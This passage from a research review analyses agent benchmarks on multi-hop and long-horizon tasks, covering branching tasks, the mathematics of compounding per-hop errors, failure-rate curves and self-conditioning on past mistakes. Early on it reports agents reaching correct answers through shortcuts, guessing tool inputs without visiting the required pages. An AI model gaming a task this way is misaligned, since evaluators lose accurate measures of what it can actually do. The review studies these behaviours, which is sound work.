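| Level | Average stops | Required pages visited | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.4 / 8.3 | 88.7% / 76.1% | 45.0% / 26.0% |
| Medium | 11.7 / 15.4 | 71.5% / 55.5% | 39.5% / 30.0% |
| Hard | 18.7 / 24.6 | 43.8% / 32.6% | 32.5% / 31.9% |
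| Extreme | 24.3 / 33.0 | 37.1% / 24.3% | 31.5% / 35.9% |

At every difficulty level, GPT-5.4 visited a smaller share of the required pages on branching tasks than on linear ones. But the branching tasks were also longer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of shape from that of length. The closest in length are the extreme linear tasks (24.3 stops) and the hard branching tasks (24.6 stops). GPT-5.4 visited 37.1% of the required pages on the linear tasks and 32.6% on the branching ones, and answered 31.5% and 31.9% correctly. Branching therefore had little visible effect on tasks of similar length.

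But shortcuts may have hidden an effect. On branching tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose with difficulty, which is hard to explain if it was solving them as intended. Agents could often use the clues to guess what to enter into a tool without finding the required page. Kim and colleagues count a correct answer as a shortcut if the agent visited fewer than 30% of the required pages. On the extreme branching tasks, shortcuts made up as much as 88% of correct answers. Excluding shortcuts would lower accuracy across all branching tasks from about 31% to between 14% and 17%, while random guessing would score 10%.

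The shortcuts also make the page counts harder to interpret. Within each level, the linear and branching tasks require about the same number of pages, since almost all the extra stops are tool steps. An agent that visits fewer pages on a branching task may have lost track of a longer set of clues, or it may have skipped pages it didn't need.

Kim and colleagues conclude that branching doesn't confuse agents that reach the right pages, but one of their results is evidence against this. Among tasks where GPT-5.4 completed at least 80% of both the page visits and the tool steps, it answered 50.3% of the linear ones correctly but only 31.7% of the branching ones. Combining results from separate branches may therefore be difficult in itself. However, the branching figure comes from only 60 tasks, and branching tasks need about three times as many tool calls on average, so length could again be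 the cause.

### Navigation errors and tool errors

Kim and colleagues also classified the wrong answers of a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. They counted a wrong answer as a navigation error if the agent had visited fewer than half of the required pages, as a tool error if it had visited enough pages but completed fewer than half of the tool steps, and as a computation error otherwise.

| Tasks | Navigation error | Tool error | Computation error | Correct |
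|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.9% | 8.6% | 27.4% | 33.1% |
| Branching | 47.3% | 3.8% | 18.2% | 30.7% |

Navigation errors were the most common errors in both sets, mainly because of the longer tasks. On easy linear tasks, they occurred in 5% of attempts, compared with 15% for tool errors and 40% for computation errors.

The method also undercounts tool errors. If an agent misses most of the pages and also misuses the tools, the method records only a navigation error. It also counts a tool step as complete if the agent called the expected tools, even with the wrong inputs. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini visited one of 14 required pages but scored 100% for tool use because it called every expected tool, using information from the wrong pages. FuncBenchGen would count such calls as faulty. The two benchmarks' findings on whether agents use tools well therefore conflict less than they seem to.

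### Search questions shaped like trees and graphs

*LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) compares two shapes of search question. Its 544 questions, generated from the links between Wikipedia pages, each describe an unnamed person, work or other item through its connections to further unnamed items. The agent can work on each branch of a tree-shaped question separately, but the clues in a graph-shaped question refer to one another. One graph-shaped question asks for a person who toured with a certain band, and describes the band partly through a festival where it played and another event where the person also performed.

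DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 11.89% of the tree-shaped questions correctly and 8.01% of the graph-shaped ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the cross-references, which prevent the agent from solving a question in parts. That is plausible, but the graph-shaped questions are also larger, with an average of 10.0 items and 12.5 connections, compared with 7.9 and 6.9 for the tree-shaped ones.

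The gap could also be due to chance. The model answered about 34 of 282 questions correctly for one shape and 21 of 262 for the other, and if shape made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in eight. Zhao and colleagues had also removed questions that an earlier DeepSeek model answered correctly in several attempts, so both scores come from questions chosen to be hard for a related model. Separate results for the two shapes would be more informative for a model at the level of GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score at 34.74%, but the paper doesn't report any.

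### Parallel and sequential plans

*TRAJECT-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can choose the right tools from a large collection of real services. In its main test, the model writes the whole plan at once instead of working in a loop, and puts a placeholder wherever it needs the result of an earlier call. A plan counts as an exact match if it contains exactly the right tools.

Most models did somewhat better on parallel tasks, where the calls are independent, than on sequential tasks, where each call depends on the one before. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match rate was 85.1% on parallel tasks and 80.7% on sequential ones, and GPT-5-mini's was 81.7% and 69.3%. Claude 4's rate was less than three points lower on sequential tasks, and Kimi K2's was slightly higher.

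The wording of the request mattered far more. When the parallel requests only hinted at what the user wanted, Claude 4's rate fell from 84.6% to 44.5%. If a benchmark's longer questions are also vaguer, readers could easily mistake the effect of wording for an effect of length.

Tasks that combined both shapes were harder than tasks with either shape alone. They had three to seven sequential steps, some of which needed two or three independent calls, and the five models tested had exact-match rates from 55.5% to 71.0%. But these tasks can require up to 21 calls, and all 200 concern travel, so the lower scores may not come from the mixed shape.

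Every model's exact-match rate fell as the number of tools in a plan grew, most steeply between three and five tools. Claude 4 and DeepSeek held up best, while o4-mini and Kimi K2 dropped sharply beyond seven. *TRAJECT-Bench* interprets the early drop as a sign that models find it particularly hard to move from short to medium-length plans. But an exact match requires every tool to be right, so the rate would fall fastest at the start even if the chance of error per tool were constant.

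## Calculating the fall that compounding errors predict

Each extra hop is another chance to fail, so an agent can answer fewer long questions than short ones even if it is no worse at the tenth hop than at the first. The per-hop success rate determines the size of this fall. To show that long chains cause some further difficulty, researchers have to calculate the expected fall and compare it with the observed scores.

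### Success as a power of the per-hop rate

Let p be the per-hop success rate, the probability that an agent completes a hop correctly given that the earlier hops were correct. Suppose that p is the same at every hop, that each hop succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that the agent never repairs an error. The agent then answers a two-hop question correctly with probability p × p, a three-hop question with probability p × p × p, and an n-hop question with probability

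S(n) = p^n.

| Per-hop success rate | 1 hop | 2 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops | 20 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set p^n equal to s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5, this gives 6.6 hops at p = 0.90, 13.5 at 0.95 and 69.0 at 0.99, so success first drops below half at 7, 14 and 69 hops. An agent that must be right 80% of the time can handle chains only about a third as long, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32.

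The half-success length grows so quickly because it depends on the error rate, 1 − p. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so Sinha and colleagues simplify the half-success length to about 0.69/(1 − p). Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. Raising per-hop accuracy from 98% to 99% adds about 35 hops, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds less than one. Reaching 99.5% doubles the length again, as does reaching 99.75%. Accuracy on single hops can therefore seem to level off near 100% while the chains an agent can complete keep getting longer.

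Because of the same sensitivity, a small error in estimating p causes a large error in the prediction. If an agent gets 950 of 1,000 single hops right, the 95% margin of error on p is about 1.4 percentage points, and the predicted success rate on 20-hop questions ranges from 27% to 48%.

The formula also needs the error rate after correct hops, which is lower than the rate across all hops because agents make many of their errors just after another error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If that pattern held throughout a long run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. Using 4.8% in the formula predicts 37% success over 20 steps, while using 3.0% predicts 54%. Errors that follow a fatal error can't make the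 answer any more wrong, so counting them exaggerates the predicted fall.

### Unequal hops and repaired errors

If hops differ in difficulty, the predicted success rate is the product of each hop's success rate, p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n, rather than the power p^n. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two stages with success rates of 90% and 80%, for a combined rate of 72%. Using the average, 85%, for both stages would give almost the same result, 72.25%.

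Using the average success rate per hop gives a larger error when one hop is much harder than the rest. If four hops each succeed 99% of the time and a fifth succeeds 50% of the time, multiplying the five rates gives 48%, but raising their average, 89.2%, to the fifth power gives 56%. The hard hop causes nearly all the failures, and adding five more easy hops would only lower success from 48% to 46%. Longer questions are more likely to contain a hard hop, so accuracy can fall with length even if most hops almost always succeed.

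Repairing errors makes the fall less steep. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before the next hop uses the wrong value, its effective per-hop success rate rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. It might do this after noticing, for example, that Hornsby died too early to be the inventor. With p = 0.95 and half of the errors repaired, the effective rate is 97.5%. Ten-hop success rises from 60% to 78%, and the half-success length doubles from about 14 hops to 27. Repairing 80% of errors would raise the effective rate to 99%.

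An agent's success rate on fresh steps does not reliably predict r. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a GPT-4 coding agent whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

Errors can also persist for several steps before the agent corrects them or they make the run fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three probabilities at each step: q that the agent introduces an error, r that it recovers from an existing error, and b that an existing error causes outright failure. If q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and the agent never recovers, half of all runs fail within about 44 steps. With r = 0.5, that point moves to nearly 270 steps. But a run that has not failed outright may still contain an uncorrected error, which in a lookup chain usually means a wrong answer.

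### Guessed answers and questions of mixed difficulty

An agent that breaks the chain can still give the right answer by guessing or remembering it. If this happens with probability g, success becomes

S(n) = p^n + (1 − p^n)g.

With p = 0.90 and g = 0.10, the chance of correctly guessing a single digit, success is 41% at ten hops and 21% at twenty, compared with 35% and 12% without guessing. Success never drops below 10%, however long the chain is. Someone who ignored the guesses and took the twentieth root of 21% would conclude that the agent completes 92.5% of hops instead of 90%. If g is known, subtracting it from the observed score and dividing the result by 1 − g gives p^n.

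An agent that remembers an intermediate answer can skip a lookup, so its success rate follows the curve for a shorter question. For example, an agent that already knows who invented the oil engine needs two lookups instead of three.

Mixed difficulty can distort the curve even more. Suppose that at every length, half the questions have hops with p = 0.99 and half have hops with p = 0.80. The average per-hop rate is then 89.5%.

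| Hops | Actual success | Predicted from the average rate | Per-hop rate implied by actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 81% | 80% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 64% | 57% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 51% | 33% | 93.4% |
| 20 | 41% | 11% | 95.7% |

By ten hops, the agent fails almost all the hard questions, so its successes come mainly from the easy ones, where each further hop lowers the success rate only slightly. The agent therefore seems to improve as the chain grows, even though its per-hop rate hasn't changed for either kind of question.

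The average rate therefore overestimates success when success rates vary between hops within a question, and underestimates it when they vary between questions. Peng and colleagues recommend multiplying the rates within each task, then averaging the results across tasks.

### The fit to FuncBenchGen

Maekawa and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 72.5% of FuncBenchGen tasks that needed five calls. If each call succeeds independently and at the same rate, that rate is the fifth root of 72.5%, or 93.8%. This predicts 53% success on ten-call tasks and 28% on twenty-call tasks, but GPT-5 scored well below that, at 38.2% and 15.0%.

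Compounding at a constant rate accounts for about 20 of the 34 points that GPT-5 lost between five and ten calls, and about 45 of the 57.5 points it lost between five and twenty. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, because even the low end of the five-call score's margin of error gives a prediction of 44% for ten calls, which is still above the observed rate.

Between ten and twenty calls, however, the formula fits almost perfectly. GPT-5's implied success rate per call is about 91% at both lengths, so these scores don't show that rate falling steadily with length.

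| Model | 5 calls, observed | 10 calls, predicted / observed | 20 calls, predicted / observed | Implied rate per call at 5, 10 and 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 53% / 38.2% | 28% / 15.0% | 93.8%, 90.8%, 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 22% / 14.4% | 5% / 6.0% | 85.8%, 82.4%, 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 10% / 13.8% | 1% / 7.2% | 79.4%, 82.0%, 87.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 3% / 7.6% | 0.1% / 4.2% | 69.3%, 77.3%, 85.3% |

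The weaker models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. GPT-5-mini's implied success rate per call rises from 69% to 85% as the task grows. This looks like the flattening that mixed difficulty produces, since GPT-5-mini is unlikely to have become more reliable on longer tasks.

The tasks are mixed, because each score averages over different graph shapes and numbers of distractors. The mix of shapes also changes with length. Maekawa and colleagues tested every possible depth for tasks of five and ten calls, and ten depths for tasks of twenty. The easiest shape, in which independent calls all feed the last one, therefore makes up a quarter of the five-call tasks, a ninth of the ten-call tasks and a tenth of the twenty-call tasks. Both this share and GPT-5's implied rate fall between five and ten calls and then hardly change, so the change in the mix may explain some or all of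 the rate's drop from 93.8% to 91%.

On tasks that need ten calls, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of those with the easiest shape, which implies a success rate of about 99% per call. Its overall score was 38.2%, so it must have solved about 32% of the tasks with other shapes, which implies about 89% per call. Removing the distractors does not improve the fit. GPT-5's score on five-call tasks then predicts 64% at ten calls, but it scored 28.9%. The five-call score comes from only 20 tasks, and the ten-call score from only 45.

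These scores can therefore show that a single constant rate doesn't describe the whole benchmark, but not whether GPT-5's tenth call was riskier than its first. Testing that would require comparing calls at different positions within tasks of the same size and shape. The implied rate is not quite the p of the basic formula, because it counts as successes any errors that the agents repaired.

The error rate for one kind of hop also may not apply to another. Sinha and colleagues put a table of numbers in the prompt and told each model which entries to look up and add. GPT-5 could process 2,176 entries in a single turn with at least 80% success, which implies about one error in 10,000 steps. On FuncBenchGen's longer tasks, where GPT-5 had to work out the order of the calls itself, the implied rate was about nine errors in 100 steps.

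### Other benchmarks

VAKRA, IBM's test with realistic company tools, allows a rough comparison of one hop with two. If the second hop were as hard as the first and nothing else added difficulty, the multi-hop score would be the square of the single-call score. For GPT-5.5, the square is 49.6% and the actual score is 52.4%. Gemini 3 Flash (36.4% predicted, 36.9% actual) and gpt-oss-120b (25.5% predicted, 25.1% actual) are even closer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.5-397B scored 8 to 14 points above the prediction. Only Llama 3.3, which rarely attempted a second call, fell well short, scoring 13.2% against a predicted 24.2%. The single-call and multi-hop questions differ, so some of the agreement may be luck. But for most models, the large drop from one call to two is no more than compounding predicts.

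In Sánchez's test on financial documents, by contrast, accuracy fell further than compounding errors predict. When given no irrelevant documents, the six models together answered 93% of the three-hop questions correctly. That implies 97.6% accuracy per hop and predicts 89% at five hops, but they achieved 66%. The test had only seven five-hop questions, so one or two unusually hard ones could account for much of the gap.

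A more direct test measures each part of a chain separately. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) had 19 models do jobs on simulated web services, such as fetching a sensor reading after an access token had expired. They tested single subtasks and chains of up to 20 subtasks, then predicted success on the chains by multiplying the single-subtask success rates for each model and service.

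The models did far better on chains of 20 subtasks than predicted. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts that it would complete about 35% of these chains, but it completed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, excluding two services whose 20-subtask chains no model completed, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%.

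The grading explains part of the gap. Wan and colleagues checked only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, so an agent could skip or fail some of the 20 and still pass. The median successful run made 14 calls. At GPT-5.5's success rate on single subtasks, we would expect a score of 72.7% if only about six subtasks had to succeed. The hop count, which is the number to use in the formula, is therefore well below the nominal length of these chains.

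Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that handles the early subtasks of a service tends to handle the later ones. Two of the remaining nine services account for 169 of the 219 failed runs. On the other seven, the models completed about 92% of the 20-subtask chains, nearly the same as the 93% they achieved on single subtasks. In almost all the failures on the two hard services, the agent had done the work correctly and then submitted a final answer that failed the check. A curve of average success against length would hide this, because it would make a large loss at one step look like a small loss at every step.

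### Failure rates per minute of human work

A related debate uses the same mathematics but measures length in human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and research engineering, and estimated how long the tasks could be before each agent's success rate fell to half. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need. Its success then halves with every additional half-life, as in radioactive decay:

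S(t) = 0.5^(t/T),

where t is the human working time and T is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

This predicts that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Humans fitted less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would leave them with less than 1% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which halves success with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

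In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the time scale. The failure rate stays constant during the task if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. The values for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the value for humans was about 0.37. Hamilton's finding persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate.

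Using k = 0.6 instead of a constant failure rate matters most far from the half-success point. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, a constant rate predicts 25% success on two-hour tasks, while k = 0.6 predicts 35%. For the agent to succeed 99% of the time, tasks can last about 52 seconds under a constant rate but only about three seconds under k = 0.6. The data can't show which prediction is right at such extremes. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, yet at 99% success it allows tasks about 20 times as long as Hamilton's does.

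Mixed difficulty can also produce a falling curve of this kind, as in the example with hops at 0.99 and 0.80, so the curve does not show that the failure rate falls within a task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, if those rates differ between tasks. It could even come from tasks whose failure rates rise.

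Running the agent twice on each task can help separate these explanations. In the mixed example, the agent answers 51% of ten-hop questions correctly. If all the questions were equally hard, it would succeed in both runs on 26% of them. Because their difficulty varies, it succeeds in both on 41%. This matches its success rate in a single run on twenty-hop questions, because at a constant failure rate, doing ten hops twice has the same chance of success as doing twenty once. If the agent succeeds in both short runs more often than in one run of twice the length, the failure rate is rising with length; if it does so less often, the rate is falling.

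When Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data, it gave no evidence that failure rates decline. It pointed to rising rates for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data set and nine of the ten strongest in the newer one. But the result disappeared for all ten when Zhao kept only the newer tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task on its own. In an experiment by Zhao, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps of a calculation right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when it continued to step 48.

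None of these analyses measures hops. A task that takes a person an hour may need three lookups or thirty, and the longer tasks in METR's collection may also be harder in other ways. A value of k from this debate therefore can't be used to predict success on a ten-hop question.

### A null model

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline that assumes no special effects, so that departures from it stand out. Peng and colleagues take the same view and propose measuring the departure as the natural logarithm of the ratio of predicted to observed success. This value is 0.32 for GPT-5 on FuncBenchGen's ten-call tasks, meaning the model did worse than predicted, and −0.73 for GPT-5.5 on APIFlow-Bench's longest chains, meaning it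 did better. The FuncBenchGen figure only roughly approximates their measure, which requires separate measurements of each stage, made with the same agent and with rules fixed in advance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the real alternative to compounding is a split between runs that go well and runs that collapse. Their main example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. Mixed difficulty probably doesn't explain the split, since the task was the same each time. The collapses also showed no clear link to the context window filling up, so a simple shortage of memory is an unlikely cause. But managing a business is not a chain of lookups with one right answer, so the example is only weak evidence about multi-hop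 questions.

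## Why later steps can fail more often than earlier ones

The formula p^n assumes that an agent is as reliable at its tenth hop as at its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption on a task that needs no searching or planning. The models became less accurate from step to step, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. Later experiments point to other causes, some of which apply better to tool-using agents.

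### The running-sum experiment

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the right replies are 88, 57 and −7. The model is given both the plan (the user's words) and the evidence (the dictionary), so any mistake comes from carrying out the steps.

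Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest addition is right, even if the total it started from was wrong, so it leaves out compounding errors. For example, if a model replies 58 instead of 57 on its second turn and then correctly adds −64 to get −6, its third turn counts as correct.

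Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so errors accumulated at an increasing rate.

Models' accuracy fell faster when they had to look up numbers and keep a running total than when they did either task alone. They stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers from the prompt. When they were given each number directly and had to keep the total, their accuracy slipped slowly.

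### Planting errors in the history

A model's accuracy at each turn could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies are correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the conversation. Any further drop as the share of wrong replies rises must come from the errors.

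Both effects appeared. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 largely overcame the first, and were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. They did not overcome the second, in which a model's own errors make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It may happen because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another wrong answer.

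Self-conditioning can explain only some of the failures on chained questions, because errors that follow a fatal one do no further harm. It can lower the score only by making the agent less likely to repair a mistake, or by causing a harmless mistake, such as a malformed call, to lead to a harmful one. It can't explain why an agent that has made no mistakes so far goes wrong at the fourth hop.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled it, as did 33% on a shopping task and 48% on a household simulation. These estimates are rough because an agent that repeats a fruitless search may be copying its own behaviour or may have no better search to try, and we can't tell which from the trace alone.

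### Models that reason before they answer

The models in the main experiment had to answer immediately. When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models write out a long chain of reasoning first, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many errors the researchers planted in earlier replies, even when every earlier reply was wrong. These models learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct results.

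Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect, and Gemma 3 models still got worse as the share of planted errors rose. But the software deleted the Qwen3 models' reasoning after each turn. It left the Gemma models' reasoning in the context, because they stopped reasoning when earlier turns lacked it. The benefit could therefore come from the Qwen3 models' training or from their shorter history. Keeping only the last few turns in the context also reduced self-conditioning in a non-thinking model.

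In the single-turn version of the task, where the model receives all the words at once, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% success, far more than the other models.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written reasoning, none of the models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got beyond six. The counts come from one uninterrupted stretch of reasoning, so they don't measure how many hops an agent can manage when a tool returns new text after each one. A list of numbers can also be added in any order, so the task is less of a chain than it looks. But the pattern was similar when the models multiplied matrices, where order matters.

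### Follow-ups from 2026

The closest follow-ups use other tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code and add two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before.

Of these skills, only recognising duplicates clearly got worse. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and its rate of copying and adding errors was roughly stable. But its chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. This seems to be because the later steps were harder. The model missed codes from 5 or 40 steps back no more often late in the run than early on. The extra errors came from missing codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which can occur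 only late in the run, and from mistaking new codes for old ones after it had seen many.

Serval also planted an error by adding 10 to the count, and in all 20 runs the model carried on counting from the wrong number. Each later step was correct given the one before, so this differs from self-conditioning. A reminder of the true count before every record corrected the model within two steps, much as restating the known values helped GPT-5 in FuncBenchGen. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and adding were affected little, if at all. An agent's tool outputs also put a lot of text between one use of a value and the next.

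*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes a more demanding test, in which gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, had to compute an MD5 hash, a standard digital fingerprint of a message, through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call and make the calls in the right order. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were correct, which implies a success rate of about 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer, though Pai and Xian had stopped some of these during development. Even if all 71 count as failures, the implied rate is 99.2%.

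When a completed run failed, the model had usually passed a wrong number to a tool, most often after mixing up the order of the four numbers. Seven long runs also skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the procedure's 64, and no successful run did. A gradual loss of reliability wouldn't produce such a precise gap.

The success rate collapsed when the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning. This seems to contradict the Qwen3 result, where thinking models did well without their old reasoning. The results may differ because the running-sum task specifies what to do next, whereas the MD5 agent has to remember where it is in the procedure. Deleting old reasoning may protect a model from its past mistakes but also make it lose its place. This can't fully explain the failures, because the model also failed, usually within the first 24 steps, when the same reasoning stayed in the context as part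 of its visible replies.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions after showing them wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated an earlier mistake. With four options and one earlier mistake, a random wrong choice would repeat it a third of the time, though the figure would be higher after several different mistakes. An agent answering a chained question might similarly recheck who invented the oil engine and wrongly settle on Hornsby again.

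### Whether agents notice their mistakes

Failed agent runs often contain evidence that the agents could have used to correct the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run ended. No agent acted on the contradiction in 88% of those cases. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

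The harmful errors also came early, typically 18% of the way through the run. This is weak evidence against later steps being riskier, because the annotator, a language model, was told to record the earliest error that contributed to the failure. An early error can also lengthen a run by causing the agents to repeat steps.

Telling an agent about its mistake helps. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new agent got 66% of the next few entries right when a note named the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was empty. Part of the gain is trivial, because the note gave the correct value for the wrong entry, which was usually one of those scored.

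When Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%, probably because the new agent left alone an entry that looked finished. In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, a corrected history helped. The difference is that the grid still held the wrong value after the rewrite, while a running total exists only in the text. Most lookups change nothing outside the context, so multi-hop questions are closer to the running sum in this respect.

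### Chained questions with the text supplied

Unlike the running sum, multi-hop questions have the added difficulty of deciding which fact to look for next. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) studied this without search by giving six reasoning models the question together with 10 or 20 passages, including all the necessary ones. They annotated the reasoning by hand and counted it as fully correct only if the model made exactly the required hops and got each one right.

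On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets tested, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1 reasoned fully correctly on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. If the chance of error per hop were constant, a model with the same two-hop result would reason fully correctly on 39% of three-hop questions and 28% of four-hop questions.

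These numbers are uncertain. The published percentages fit a split of 30, 19 and 11 questions, in which case 9% is one question. With that split, the two-hop figure has a margin of error of about 18 points, and a value at the low end of that range would predict scores close to the observed ones. The measure is also strict, because one unnecessary hop disqualifies an otherwise perfect chain. DeepSeek-R1 answered far more MuSiQue questions correctly than its reasoning score would suggest.

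Larger models performed better as the number of hops grew, but they also made irrelevant hops. On four-hop questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made irrelevant hops before or between the required ones 45% of the time, and a small Qwen model did so 73% of the time. These hops accompanied wrong answers more often than irrelevant hops made after the required ones. In an agent with tools, they would also add calls and text.

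Another of the question sets shows that four hops need not be hard. Some of its questions ask, for example, whether the directors of two films come from the same country, which takes four passages: one for each film and one for each director. All six models reasoned fully correctly on 94% to 100% of these. The two films are independent, so the longest chain is two hops instead of four, and the question names both starting points. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the models also recognise the pattern from their training.

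### Which errors grow with the number of steps

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on seven tasks whose length they could vary, such as tracking a coin through up to 50 flips, multiplying long numbers and counting objects. The models wrote out each step, and the researchers sorted the errors by type. As the tasks got longer, one or two types per task accounted for most of the growing number of failures, while the other types together barely changed.

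Many of the errors that became more frequent involved taking the wrong item from the prompt. In the coin task, a named person either flips the coin or doesn't at each step. At 50 steps, 79% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were wrong names, which suggests that it had lost its place in the list. When counting objects, 96% of errors were wrong names, and in long sums, 76% were wrong operations, such as adding instead of subtracting. In multiplication, the model instead skipped digits or shifted results by the wrong number of places.

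The model has to recall more names in longer tasks, so it would recall more wrong names even if the chance of an error at each step stayed the same. But it also has to update the coin at every step, and mistakes in updating it did not grow in the same way. Recall seems to become harder when there are more similar items to choose from, as with the duplicate codes in Serval's ledger. Li and colleagues report errors by task length, not by step position, so their data can't show whether later steps failed more often than earlier ones.

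The models often had the right answer available internally. Li and colleagues traced many errors to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one place in the text to another. Switching off selected heads at the points where Qwen2.5-7B went wrong raised its average accuracy from 42% to 61%. Newer training helped more on some tasks. Qwen3-8B, about the same size, solved 99% of the 50-step coin problems even without its long thinking mode, compared with 46% for Qwen2.5-7B.

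### Hard steps and recovery

If long contexts and past mistakes were the only problems, running each step in a fresh context should solve them. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tests this with a puzzle in which two rows of *n* coloured pieces swap places on a board. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for 12 pieces of each colour. The prompt explains a strategy that always works. Each call to the model shows only the current board and asks for one move and the resulting board.

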